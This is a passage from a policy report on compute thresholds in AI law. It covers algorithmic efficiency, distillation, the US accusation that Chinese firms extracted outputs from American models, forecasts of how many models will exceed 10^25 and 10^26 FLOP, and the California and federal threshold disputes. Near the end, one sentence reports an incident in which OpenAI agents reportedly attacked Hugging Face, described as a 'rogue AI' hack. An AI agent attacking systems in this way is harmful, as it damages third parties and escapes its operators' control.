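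*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, shows that the conclusion depends on the measure. The gap between the leader and those behind always closes eventually if the score has an upper limit. Without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than log(log(compute)). The Rosetta Stone scale rises with log(compute), so the gap does not close on that scale.

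The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a leader's model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and a follower's on 2%, and both later cut their error rates tenfold. The difference in error rates falls from 1 percentage point to 0.1. But the longest task each model can finish without a mistake half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. That length rises from about 69 steps to 693 for the leader and from 35 to 347 for the follower, so the difference in task length grows tenfold.

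Some dangerous abilities have a threshold beyond which further improvement may add little to the harm, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to reach such thresholds eventually, so that limits on compute only delay this. Other dangers, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly the attacker adapts to a defence, have no obvious upper limit.

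*Meek Models* and Pilz et al. therefore agree that a particular dangerous ability will spread, which is the point that matters most for a rule against it. They disagree about how much of an advantage the leading developers will keep for defence. The convergence result is a weak guide to that advantage over the next few years, because the gap between the leaders and the rest can widen for a long time before it closes.

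Data on released models show both effects. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the contributions of training compute, shared progress, the developer's own methods and features of the individual model. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Shared progress over the same period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

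The figure of 8,000 deserves some caution because it compares the models that used the least compute to reach a low score, and some of these may owe their efficiency to stronger "teacher" models or to training aimed at the test. The frontier comparison also has a weakness, since it starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B although the stronger GPT-4 was already available. Still, the general pattern is the one Pilz and colleagues predicted, with developers needing far more compute to advance the frontier and far less to match what others had already done.

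### When improvements favour large training runs

Large developers gain more from a better algorithm if its benefit grows with the size of the training run, as in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs. The discussion so far has treated the benefit as the same for everyone. In the revised version of their study comparing the two architectures, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer training with 10^16 FLOP might have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms. Developers at the frontier gained thousands-fold. Over the same decade, Moore's law would have delivered about 32-fold from hardware.

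Scale dependence weakens the access effect in particular. Suppose a new method's advantage grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's did over the LSTM. If the method cut the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run by a factor of 1,000, it would cut the compute needed for a 10^22 FLOP run by a factor of less than 30. A small developer could therefore adopt the method the day it was published and still fall further behind.

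Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to proposals to cap the size of training runs by law. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research into better algorithms, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, capability would rise more slowly under a fixed cap, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But if runs keep growing, restricting research would probably do less than its supporters hope, because scale-dependent improvements become more obvious as runs get larger.

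There is less evidence beyond pre-training. Reinforcement learning seems to work poorly on small models, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also favours scale, but found no conclusive measurements.

The pattern may also not survive a lasting limit on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they would have more reason to seek methods that work well in small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. A cap on training compute might then work well for a few years and less well afterwards. Fogelson and colleagues add that scale dependence does not change their long-run result, because in their equations it only makes the leader's effective compute grow faster.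 Abilities with an upper limit would still spread, but later.

### From a large cluster to a single chip

A simple calculation shows how far the access effect could go. Take one accelerator, a chip designed for AI, that performs 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. In a year it delivers

10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today needs about 7,900 times the compute the cluster can supply in a year. The wait until a year of training is enough, in years, is log(7,900) divided by the log of the factor by which the required compute falls annually. That is about eight years at 3× a year, about four at 10×, and just over two at 60×. The table adds larger clusters and the slowest rate from the small experiments.

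| Hardware | FLOP in a year | Wait at 1.6× a year | At 3× | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accelerator | 1.3 × 10^22 | 19 years | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 100 accelerators | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9.3 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 accelerators | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 years | 1.9 years | 11 months | 6 months |

These figures assume that chips do not improve. If hardware also improved 1.4-fold a year, as in *Meek Models*, the eight-year wait at 3× would fall to a little over six years.

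The estimated waits are too short because they omit several factors, including memory. With the usual balance between model size and data, a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP trains a model of about 10 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 160 gigabytes in total, twice the memory of an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100. Engineers can reduce this requirement, but doing so usually slows training. A model that small might also lack the capacity to hold all the information stored in the larger model.

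Data could be a harder obstacle. If much of the fall in required compute comes from better training data, the chip's owner needs that data, and companies may not publish it. The calculation also leaves no compute for post-training, failed attempts or the experiments before a successful run. The faster rates are catch-up rates, which are too high for someone training alone from scratch.

*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, considers how an international agreement would fare if the trend continued. Under the agreement, governments would prohibit training above a set number of FLOP and move all large clusters into monitored data centres. This would work only if training a dangerous model took more compute than the threshold allows and more chips than an unmonitored cluster contains. As efficiency improved, governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. If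 a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, compute-based governance would probably become infeasible. The paper gives no date for this and classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

The single-accelerator calculation supports the direction of this argument but leaves the timing very uncertain. Any steady fall in the compute needed eventually brings a fixed capability within reach of one chip, but the wait could be anywhere from about two to nineteen years. A consumer chip is also slower and has less memory than the accelerator in the example. Nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the true figure were 10^28, the wait would be about four years longer if the compute needed fell 3× a year, and two years longer if it fell 10× a year.

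Governments would have trouble well before a single chip was enough. If efficiency improved 10× a year, a cluster of 100 accelerators could train today's 10^26-FLOP capability within about two years, half as long as it would take for one chip. Developers might also train one model across several permitted clusters linked over the internet. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or by lowering their maximum size. Lowering the maximum size would require inspectors to track many more owners, and more still after each further gain in efficiency.

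## How does distillation carry capability below a threshold?

Distillation gives one model (the student) much of the ability of a stronger one (the teacher) for a fraction of the training compute, so a model below a compute threshold can have similar abilities to one above it. The American state laws do not add the teacher's compute to the student's total. The EU adds only the compute used to produce the student's data.

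### Learning from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, if the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the training software raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of every other word. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The teacher might give Canberra 93%, Sydney 4% and Melbourne 1%. The loss for that step is

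loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. These probabilities hold more information than a single word does. They indicate, for example, that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not, so the student needs fewer examples.

Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all its probabilities. A simpler method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers to many prompts. This is not distillation in the original sense, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, but most people now use the word for both methods.

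Training on a teacher's text saves compute because the text is better suited to the purpose than most of the web. A teacher can write hundreds of thousands of worked solutions that demonstrate exactly the skills the developer wants. The student also avoids a lot of trial and error. If a small model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 attempts to find one success to reward, while the teacher can supply a correct solution directly. Finally, the student has usually already learned language and general facts in pre-training, so distillation doesn't have to teach them from scratch.

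### How much compute it saves

The best-known early example is DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019. It had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, Google's BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's performance on a set of language tests. It also took less compute to train, but the reduction was smaller than summaries often report. Their figure of about 3% of BERT's training compute seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for much longer.

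More recent evidence comes from reasoning models. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released several smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Epoch AI estimates that these came to around 4 billion tokens. For the student with 32 billion parameters, the fine-tuning therefore took about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

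That is roughly 0.02% of the compute that Alibaba had already spent on the underlying Qwen model.

The table's scores and the compute figure for R1 come from Epoch AI. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The compute figures for the student models assume that Alibaba trained each Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Total training compute | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
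|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student took almost as much compute in total as R1, because most of the student's compute went into pre-training. But the 7B student reached 95% of R1's score on MATH with about a fifth of the compute. The two smallest students, including this one, had an advantage on that test because they started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics.

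Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold compared with ordinary training, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. This large difference suggests that neither test is a safe guide to general ability, and evidence from broader sets of tests is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

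Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold, while keeping about 95% of the teacher's performance across a broad range of tasks. It expects much larger savings for a narrow set of skills. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability should plan for these larger savings, since someone who wants only that ability doesn't need to preserve the teacher's other skills.

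### Whose compute counts?

Suppose one company trains a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP, and another trains a student model with 10^24 FLOP, partly on 100 billion tokens generated by the teacher. (Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained about that much text from Anthropic's Claude.) If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token, it needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, or 10^23 FLOP for all 100 billion. If the student's developer keeps only one answer in ten, the teacher must generate ten times as much text, which takes 10^24 FLOP.

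| Compute included | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus writing the answers it trained on | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus writing the discarded answers | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 1.02 × 10^26 |

Only the last total exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 or the American one of 10^26, and none of these laws uses it.

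The third total, 2.0 × 10^24, follows the European Commission's guidelines. When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, providers should generally count all compute that contributed to its capabilities. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best ten, they must count the compute for all 100. But they need not count the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The compute used to generate the 100 billion tokens would therefore count toward the student's total only if the tokens were private. To reach 10^25, the student would need about 9 trillion private tokens from the teacher, including discarded answers.

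The rule is also awkward to apply when someone else owns the teacher model. A developer who buys answers from a rival usually does not know how many parameters the rival's model has, so the developer can only guess how much compute it used to generate them.

A company that distils capability into an existing model may have no duties as a provider. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32B Qwen model used about 0.02% of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold at which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

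The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold may not cover distilled models either. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model designated this way must have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A distilled model that stays a few months behind the frontier might never meet that test, even if it is more capable than every model the law covered a year earlier.

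California's law leads to the first total, 1.0 × 10^24, because the definition in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not mention synthetic data, and a student with its own parameters is not a modified version of its teacher. The legislators did foresee the general problem, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that further legislation might then be needed.

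The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced from such a model by "knowledge distillation" at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

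This second definition would not have covered the student in the example, which would cost about $700,000 to train at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The definition would also have excluded a student as large as its teacher, and developers could have disputed what "similar" capabilities meant.

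The March 2026 amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost test, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York now counts compute the way California does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The change probably mattered most for the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own large ones. Most outside companies that distilled cheaply would have been exempt under either version.

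Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would be a poor fix, because it would cover every small customer-service model trained on a frontier model's answers as well as the student in the example. A separate test for distilled models, as in New York's original act, makes more sense if it is based on what the student can do rather than what it cost. Regulators would still need to know which data a developer had used, and a developer who had broken a rival's terms of use to get it would have good reason to hide it.

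### How far a follower can get

A student that only imitates its teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes and has no obvious way to surpass it. Filtering can change this when a computer can check the answers. If a teacher solves a type of math problem 40% of the time, the developer can discard the wrong solutions and train the student only on correct ones. The developer can also combine the strengths of several teachers, or train the student further with reinforcement learning. Still, Epoch AI expects distillation mainly to help followers catch up. Followers would need better methods or data of their own to overtake the leaders, although one already close behind needs a smaller improvement to get ahead.

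Much of what the student loses does not appear on the easier tests. In the table, the 1.5B student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 47% of its score on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%. Small models have less room for factual knowledge, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. Developers may also tune a distilled model for particular benchmarks, which makes its scores overstate its general ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could match the full range of abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

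Worked solutions are not enough for every skill either. To reason well in many different settings, such as software projects where an action has consequences several steps later, a model typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Followers therefore still have to build the training environments and pay for the compute.

Distillation also depends on access to a stronger model. The leading companies could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Followers would then have to learn from weaker teachers, though they would keep the data they had already collected. Even with full access, followers have to wait for a release, gather data and train. The four-month average lag of open-weight models, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, is consistent with this delay. It is also consistent with developers copying the leaders'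 methods without using their outputs, and Epoch AI's index does not separate the two explanations.

### The dispute between the United States and China

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the advisory, the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier. They allegedly used grey-market intermediaries to evade regional restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

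Four billion tokens were enough to train the models distilled from R1, so extraction on this scale could plausibly make a large difference, though it is harder to tell how much it helped any particular model. R1 is the most relevant case for compute thresholds because it came close to OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 on some benchmarks with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold, and that o1 took about 4 × 10^25, which is above it. The agencies say that DeepSeek used distilled American data to train R1, and that the company's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of that data.

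This comparison has two weaknesses. The figure for o1 is a guess, and the list of American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, well after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that the ministry argued distillation is a common and neutral technique which American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over the accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe distillation as legitimate and useful in AI research, but they object to the scale of the extraction and how the companies got access.

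In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The available evidence suggests that distillation is only one of several factors. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if they could get most of what they needed from American models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two companies combined. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but does not eliminate it. A saving of that size could still keep a developer below a compute threshold. If it needed only a fifth as much compute, it could match a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP by using 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

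## How quickly does a fixed threshold stop covering the models it was meant for?

A legal threshold fixed at one number of FLOP becomes less accurate in two ways. Better methods let developers train highly capable models with less compute than the law specifies, so its duties don't apply to those models. Training budgets also keep growing, so more models pass the threshold each year, including many that are far from the best of their time. Lowering the threshold would cover the capable models again but also many ordinary ones, while raising it would exclude ordinary models along with more of the capable ones. In late 2026, Anthropic, California's lawmakers and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, disagreed on this choice.

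### When a capability falls below the threshold

The time until a capability needs less compute than a threshold follows the same formula as a follower's delay in matching a leader, with the threshold in place of the follower's compute. For a tenfold gap, such as from 10^26 to 10^25, this is 1 ÷ log10(g) years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The table applies the formula to this gap and two others, across the range of published rates.

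| Annual fall in compute needed | From 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^27 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.3 years | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 2.23× | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 3× | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 60× | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, another developer could reproduce the ability with 10^26 FLOP a year later and would have no obligations under the state laws. At 10× a year, this would take about six months.

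The column for 10^26 to 10^25 also shows how much time a legislature gains by lowering its threshold from the American number to the European one. The gain is the same for every capability. At 3× a year, it is only about two years, which is not much longer than a bill can take to pass and come into force.

These are the earliest possible dates, because someone still has to choose to train the smaller model. Leading companies have mostly used their efficiency gains to make better models, which tends to keep their largest ones above the threshold. Models that fall below it are more likely to come from developers behind the leaders, or to be the smaller, cheaper versions that leading companies sell alongside their best models. The 60× row is a stress test based on catch-up progress.

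The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, introduced by President Biden's executive order in October 2023, will be more than three years old when New York's law first applies it in January 2027. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period will take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the end, which is below the European threshold. At 1.6× a year, it will take about 2 × 10^25.

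Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope but warns that a static threshold will miss efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows about 1.7× a year, which is near the bottom of the published range. Even at that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in less than four and a half years.

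### When ordinary models rise above it

The opposite error comes from growth in training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. It projects how much compute the world will have for AI, estimates how much of it developers will use to train models for release, and divides that amount among models of different sizes.

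For the growth of total compute they had two figures that disagreed. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast based on chip supply and data centre construction gave 3.4× for all AI computing. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They call this weighting subjective. They then assume that training released models takes 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses.

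The simulation divides training compute among models according to a fairly stable pattern in the database. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold band used about 9%. The simulation draws models for each band until they use up that band's share, and it repeats this process 1,000 times with different assumptions.

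The count depends heavily on the largest training run's share of the year's total training compute. At most two developers can train at that scale if the share is half, and at most twenty if it is 5%. The share has historically been mostly between 10% and 50%. Kumar and Manning use a range from 5% to 50%, weighted towards the low end because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale.

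The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models above each threshold, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above each threshold rises every year. In the median forecast, 22 models pass 10^25 FLOP during 2025 and 48 during 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would instead cover about 15 new models each year. Epoch AI's own projection is similar for the near term, with roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and rises to more than 200 by 2030.

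Kumar and Manning tested their method by using it to estimate model counts for 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside their 90% intervals. The test gives only limited support for the method, because they had fitted it to data from those same years and the intervals are wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the true number was 54.

Data from after the fitting period are a better test. The forecasting model gives 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to Epoch AI's count of 24, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its actual value. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI's count had reached 30, including six models released in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but well within the forecast interval.

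The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. Only two publicly available models had passed that number by April 2025, and the leading companies seldom publish their training compute, so later counts depend on outside estimates. The forecast may be somewhat high because it assumes that developers will keep putting a steady share of their growing compute into ever larger released models. But OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and developers have also found other uses for their chips, such as research experiments.

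Estimates of the share of compute that goes to training vary widely, but an error in this share would change the dates in Kumar and Manning's projections more than the trend. If the true share were only a quarter of what they assume, the number of models above the threshold would still grow rapidly, but it would reach each projected level about a year later, because they expect total compute to grow about fourfold each year.

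The number of models with legal duties could be lower or higher than the forecast. It could be lower because some models above 10^25 are available only in China, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It could be higher because Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

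Whether a long list is a mistake depends on the purpose of the rule. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If efficiency has improved 3× a year since December 2023, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP today can train a model that would have required 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP then, about five times Gemini Ultra's training compute. Such a model may be ordinary for 2026 and still be more capable than anything the drafters of the European threshold had seen. If efficiency has improved 1.6× a year, the same 10^25 FLOP would produce a model slightly behind Gemini Ultra.

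A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers too many models if the rule is meant for the 10 or 20 most advanced, but it may be right to cover them all if the rule is aimed at a dangerous ability. In the second case, the regulator needs either more money and staff to handle the growing number of models or a quick way to clear the harmless ones.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Anthropic had supported transparency laws such as SB 53, but in June Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that such measures were no longer enough. By mid-October a stricter federal bill was circulating in Congress, and Sacks said Anthropic had written it. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's proposal applies the same threshold to large developers.

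Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the point on November 30, after Amodei again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models are now near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules at 10^25 would impose costs on small companies with much less capable models. Established laboratories could absorb those costs more easily, he argued.

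California's officials had meanwhile taken the opposite view in a report published on November 18, which found that a threshold of 10^26 alone was too narrow. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), their recommendations also included mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model.

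In December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the American threshold does not cover most of one leading developer's new models in the first year that any state has applied it.

On December 7 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. AB 1 would lower California's threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed the bill, though their support does not commit their employers.

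AB 1 would also change who counts as a large developer. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AB 1 would instead apply its strictest requirements to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to the official summary, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Only these companies would have to accept state-assigned evaluators working inside them. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that could escape the revenue test because it has no product to sell.

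This second test answers much of Sacks's objection. Heim and Koessler put the cost of training at 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, and computing has become cheaper since then, so a start-up could exceed the proposed threshold. But the strictest requirements would apply only if it spent many times that sum every year. It would still face the bill's basic duties, which would be heavier than those under SB 53. For example, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

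The forecasts support Sacks's "eventually" better than his "most of Silicon Valley". The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which is a lot for a regulator to supervise, but one company often releases several, and some of the companies are Chinese. The total could be much larger if the law also covered start-ups that adapt existing models. California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. Under a 10^25 threshold, someone could read that rule to mean that a start-up has its own frontier model if it fine-tunes an open model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Few open models are large enough to raise this question at a threshold of 10^26, but it matters much more at 10^25, and a clear exemption for small modifications, like the EU's one-third rule, would help.

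A lower compute threshold would not have closed every gap in SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Bauer-Kahan's summary describes this as unclear. The reporting threshold concerns the kind of incident a company must report, not FLOP, and AB 1 addresses it separately by widening the definition of a reportable incident.

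### How leading models can be near 10^27 and most Claude models below 10^26

Sacks was describing the leading models and McCandlish most of one company's models, so their statements don't contradict each other. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10^27 FLOP and then releases four smaller ones, each trained with between 2 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP and partly on the large model's outputs. Its leading model used 10^27 FLOP, but 80% of its models used less than 10^26.

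Other companies may also train larger models than Anthropic does. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 has two models above 10^27 and 53 between 10^25 and 10^26. Their method would lead one to expect a few enormous training runs alongside many smaller ones.

Different choices about what to include in the total could widen the gap further. Outsiders often have to estimate compute from a company's hardware, which gives an upper limit on what the company could have used. A cluster of 300,000 of the accelerators from the earlier single-chip calculation could deliver nearly 10^27 FLOP in three months, but the owner might well split that time among several models and many experiments.

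McCandlish's post gives no compute total for any individual model, so readers cannot tell which models are the exceptions or whether the most capable Claude models are among them. It also does not make clear whether the totals include post-training, as California's definition requires. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 would both be "below 10^26", but only the first could cross the threshold with a little more reinforcement learning.

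If the exceptions above 10^26 are Anthropic's strongest models, the American threshold still covers the models that most need attention, and the company remains a frontier developer with duties towards the state. It would lose only the duties that attach to each model, such as publishing a report on every new frontier model. If the strongest models are below 10^26, the threshold has failed at its main task. McCandlish can know the figures but also works for a company that is campaigning for the lower number, so publishing the totals would make the case much stronger.

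Sacks's figure of 10^27 needs the same caution, because EconoTimes reports it without naming a model or a method of counting. Even if the figure is right, it is the size of the largest training runs, which is a poor guide to what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

### Hooker's criticism and the case for a rough filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like those governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

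Much of the argument rests on small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for instance, did better than Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates that had come out only seven months before. The difference in size is more than twentyfold, but size exaggerates the saving in compute, because Meta trained its model on far more text. The formula from the start of the report gives

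Falcon: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large saving in seven months. But Falcon was probably inefficient for its budget, and one pair of models is a bad basis for a trend.

Hooker also pointed to methods that improve a model without adding much training compute, including better data, distillation and techniques used when the model runs. She doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. She still saw a role for compute, recommending thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

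Governor Newsom raised a similar doubt when he vetoed SB 1047 that autumn, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to both criticisms. Like Heim and Koessler, it defends compute as a first filter for deciding which models to test, mainly because of cost. Without a threshold, it argues, every start-up would have to run slow, expensive tests on every model, including thousands of evaluations of models that nobody had reason to fear.

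A filter for this purpose only has to be easy to apply and roughly right. Transformer considers the obvious substitutes, a model's number of users or its demonstrated impact, worse because they become known only after release. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, likewise told reporters that the FLOP count is "sort of the best thing we have", in an article carried by SecurityWeek. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says in a 2025 commentary that lawmakers in every field draw lines through quantities that vary continuously, but it also warns that compute thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete.

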